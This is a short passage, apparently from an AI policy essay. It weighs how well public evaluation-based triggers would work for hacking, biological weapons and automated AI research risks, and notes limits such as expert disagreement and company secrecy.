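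How well this would work depends on the danger. It would work well for hacking, where tests are repeatable and companies can publish the numbers without revealing the exploits. For novel biological weapons, the trigger would have to be an expert rating or a score only loosely related to the danger, and the full results would mainly show how much the experts disagree. For automated AI research, the most important measurements are company secrets, so the public couldn't check the trigger or the results and would have to rely on a reviewer such as METR.
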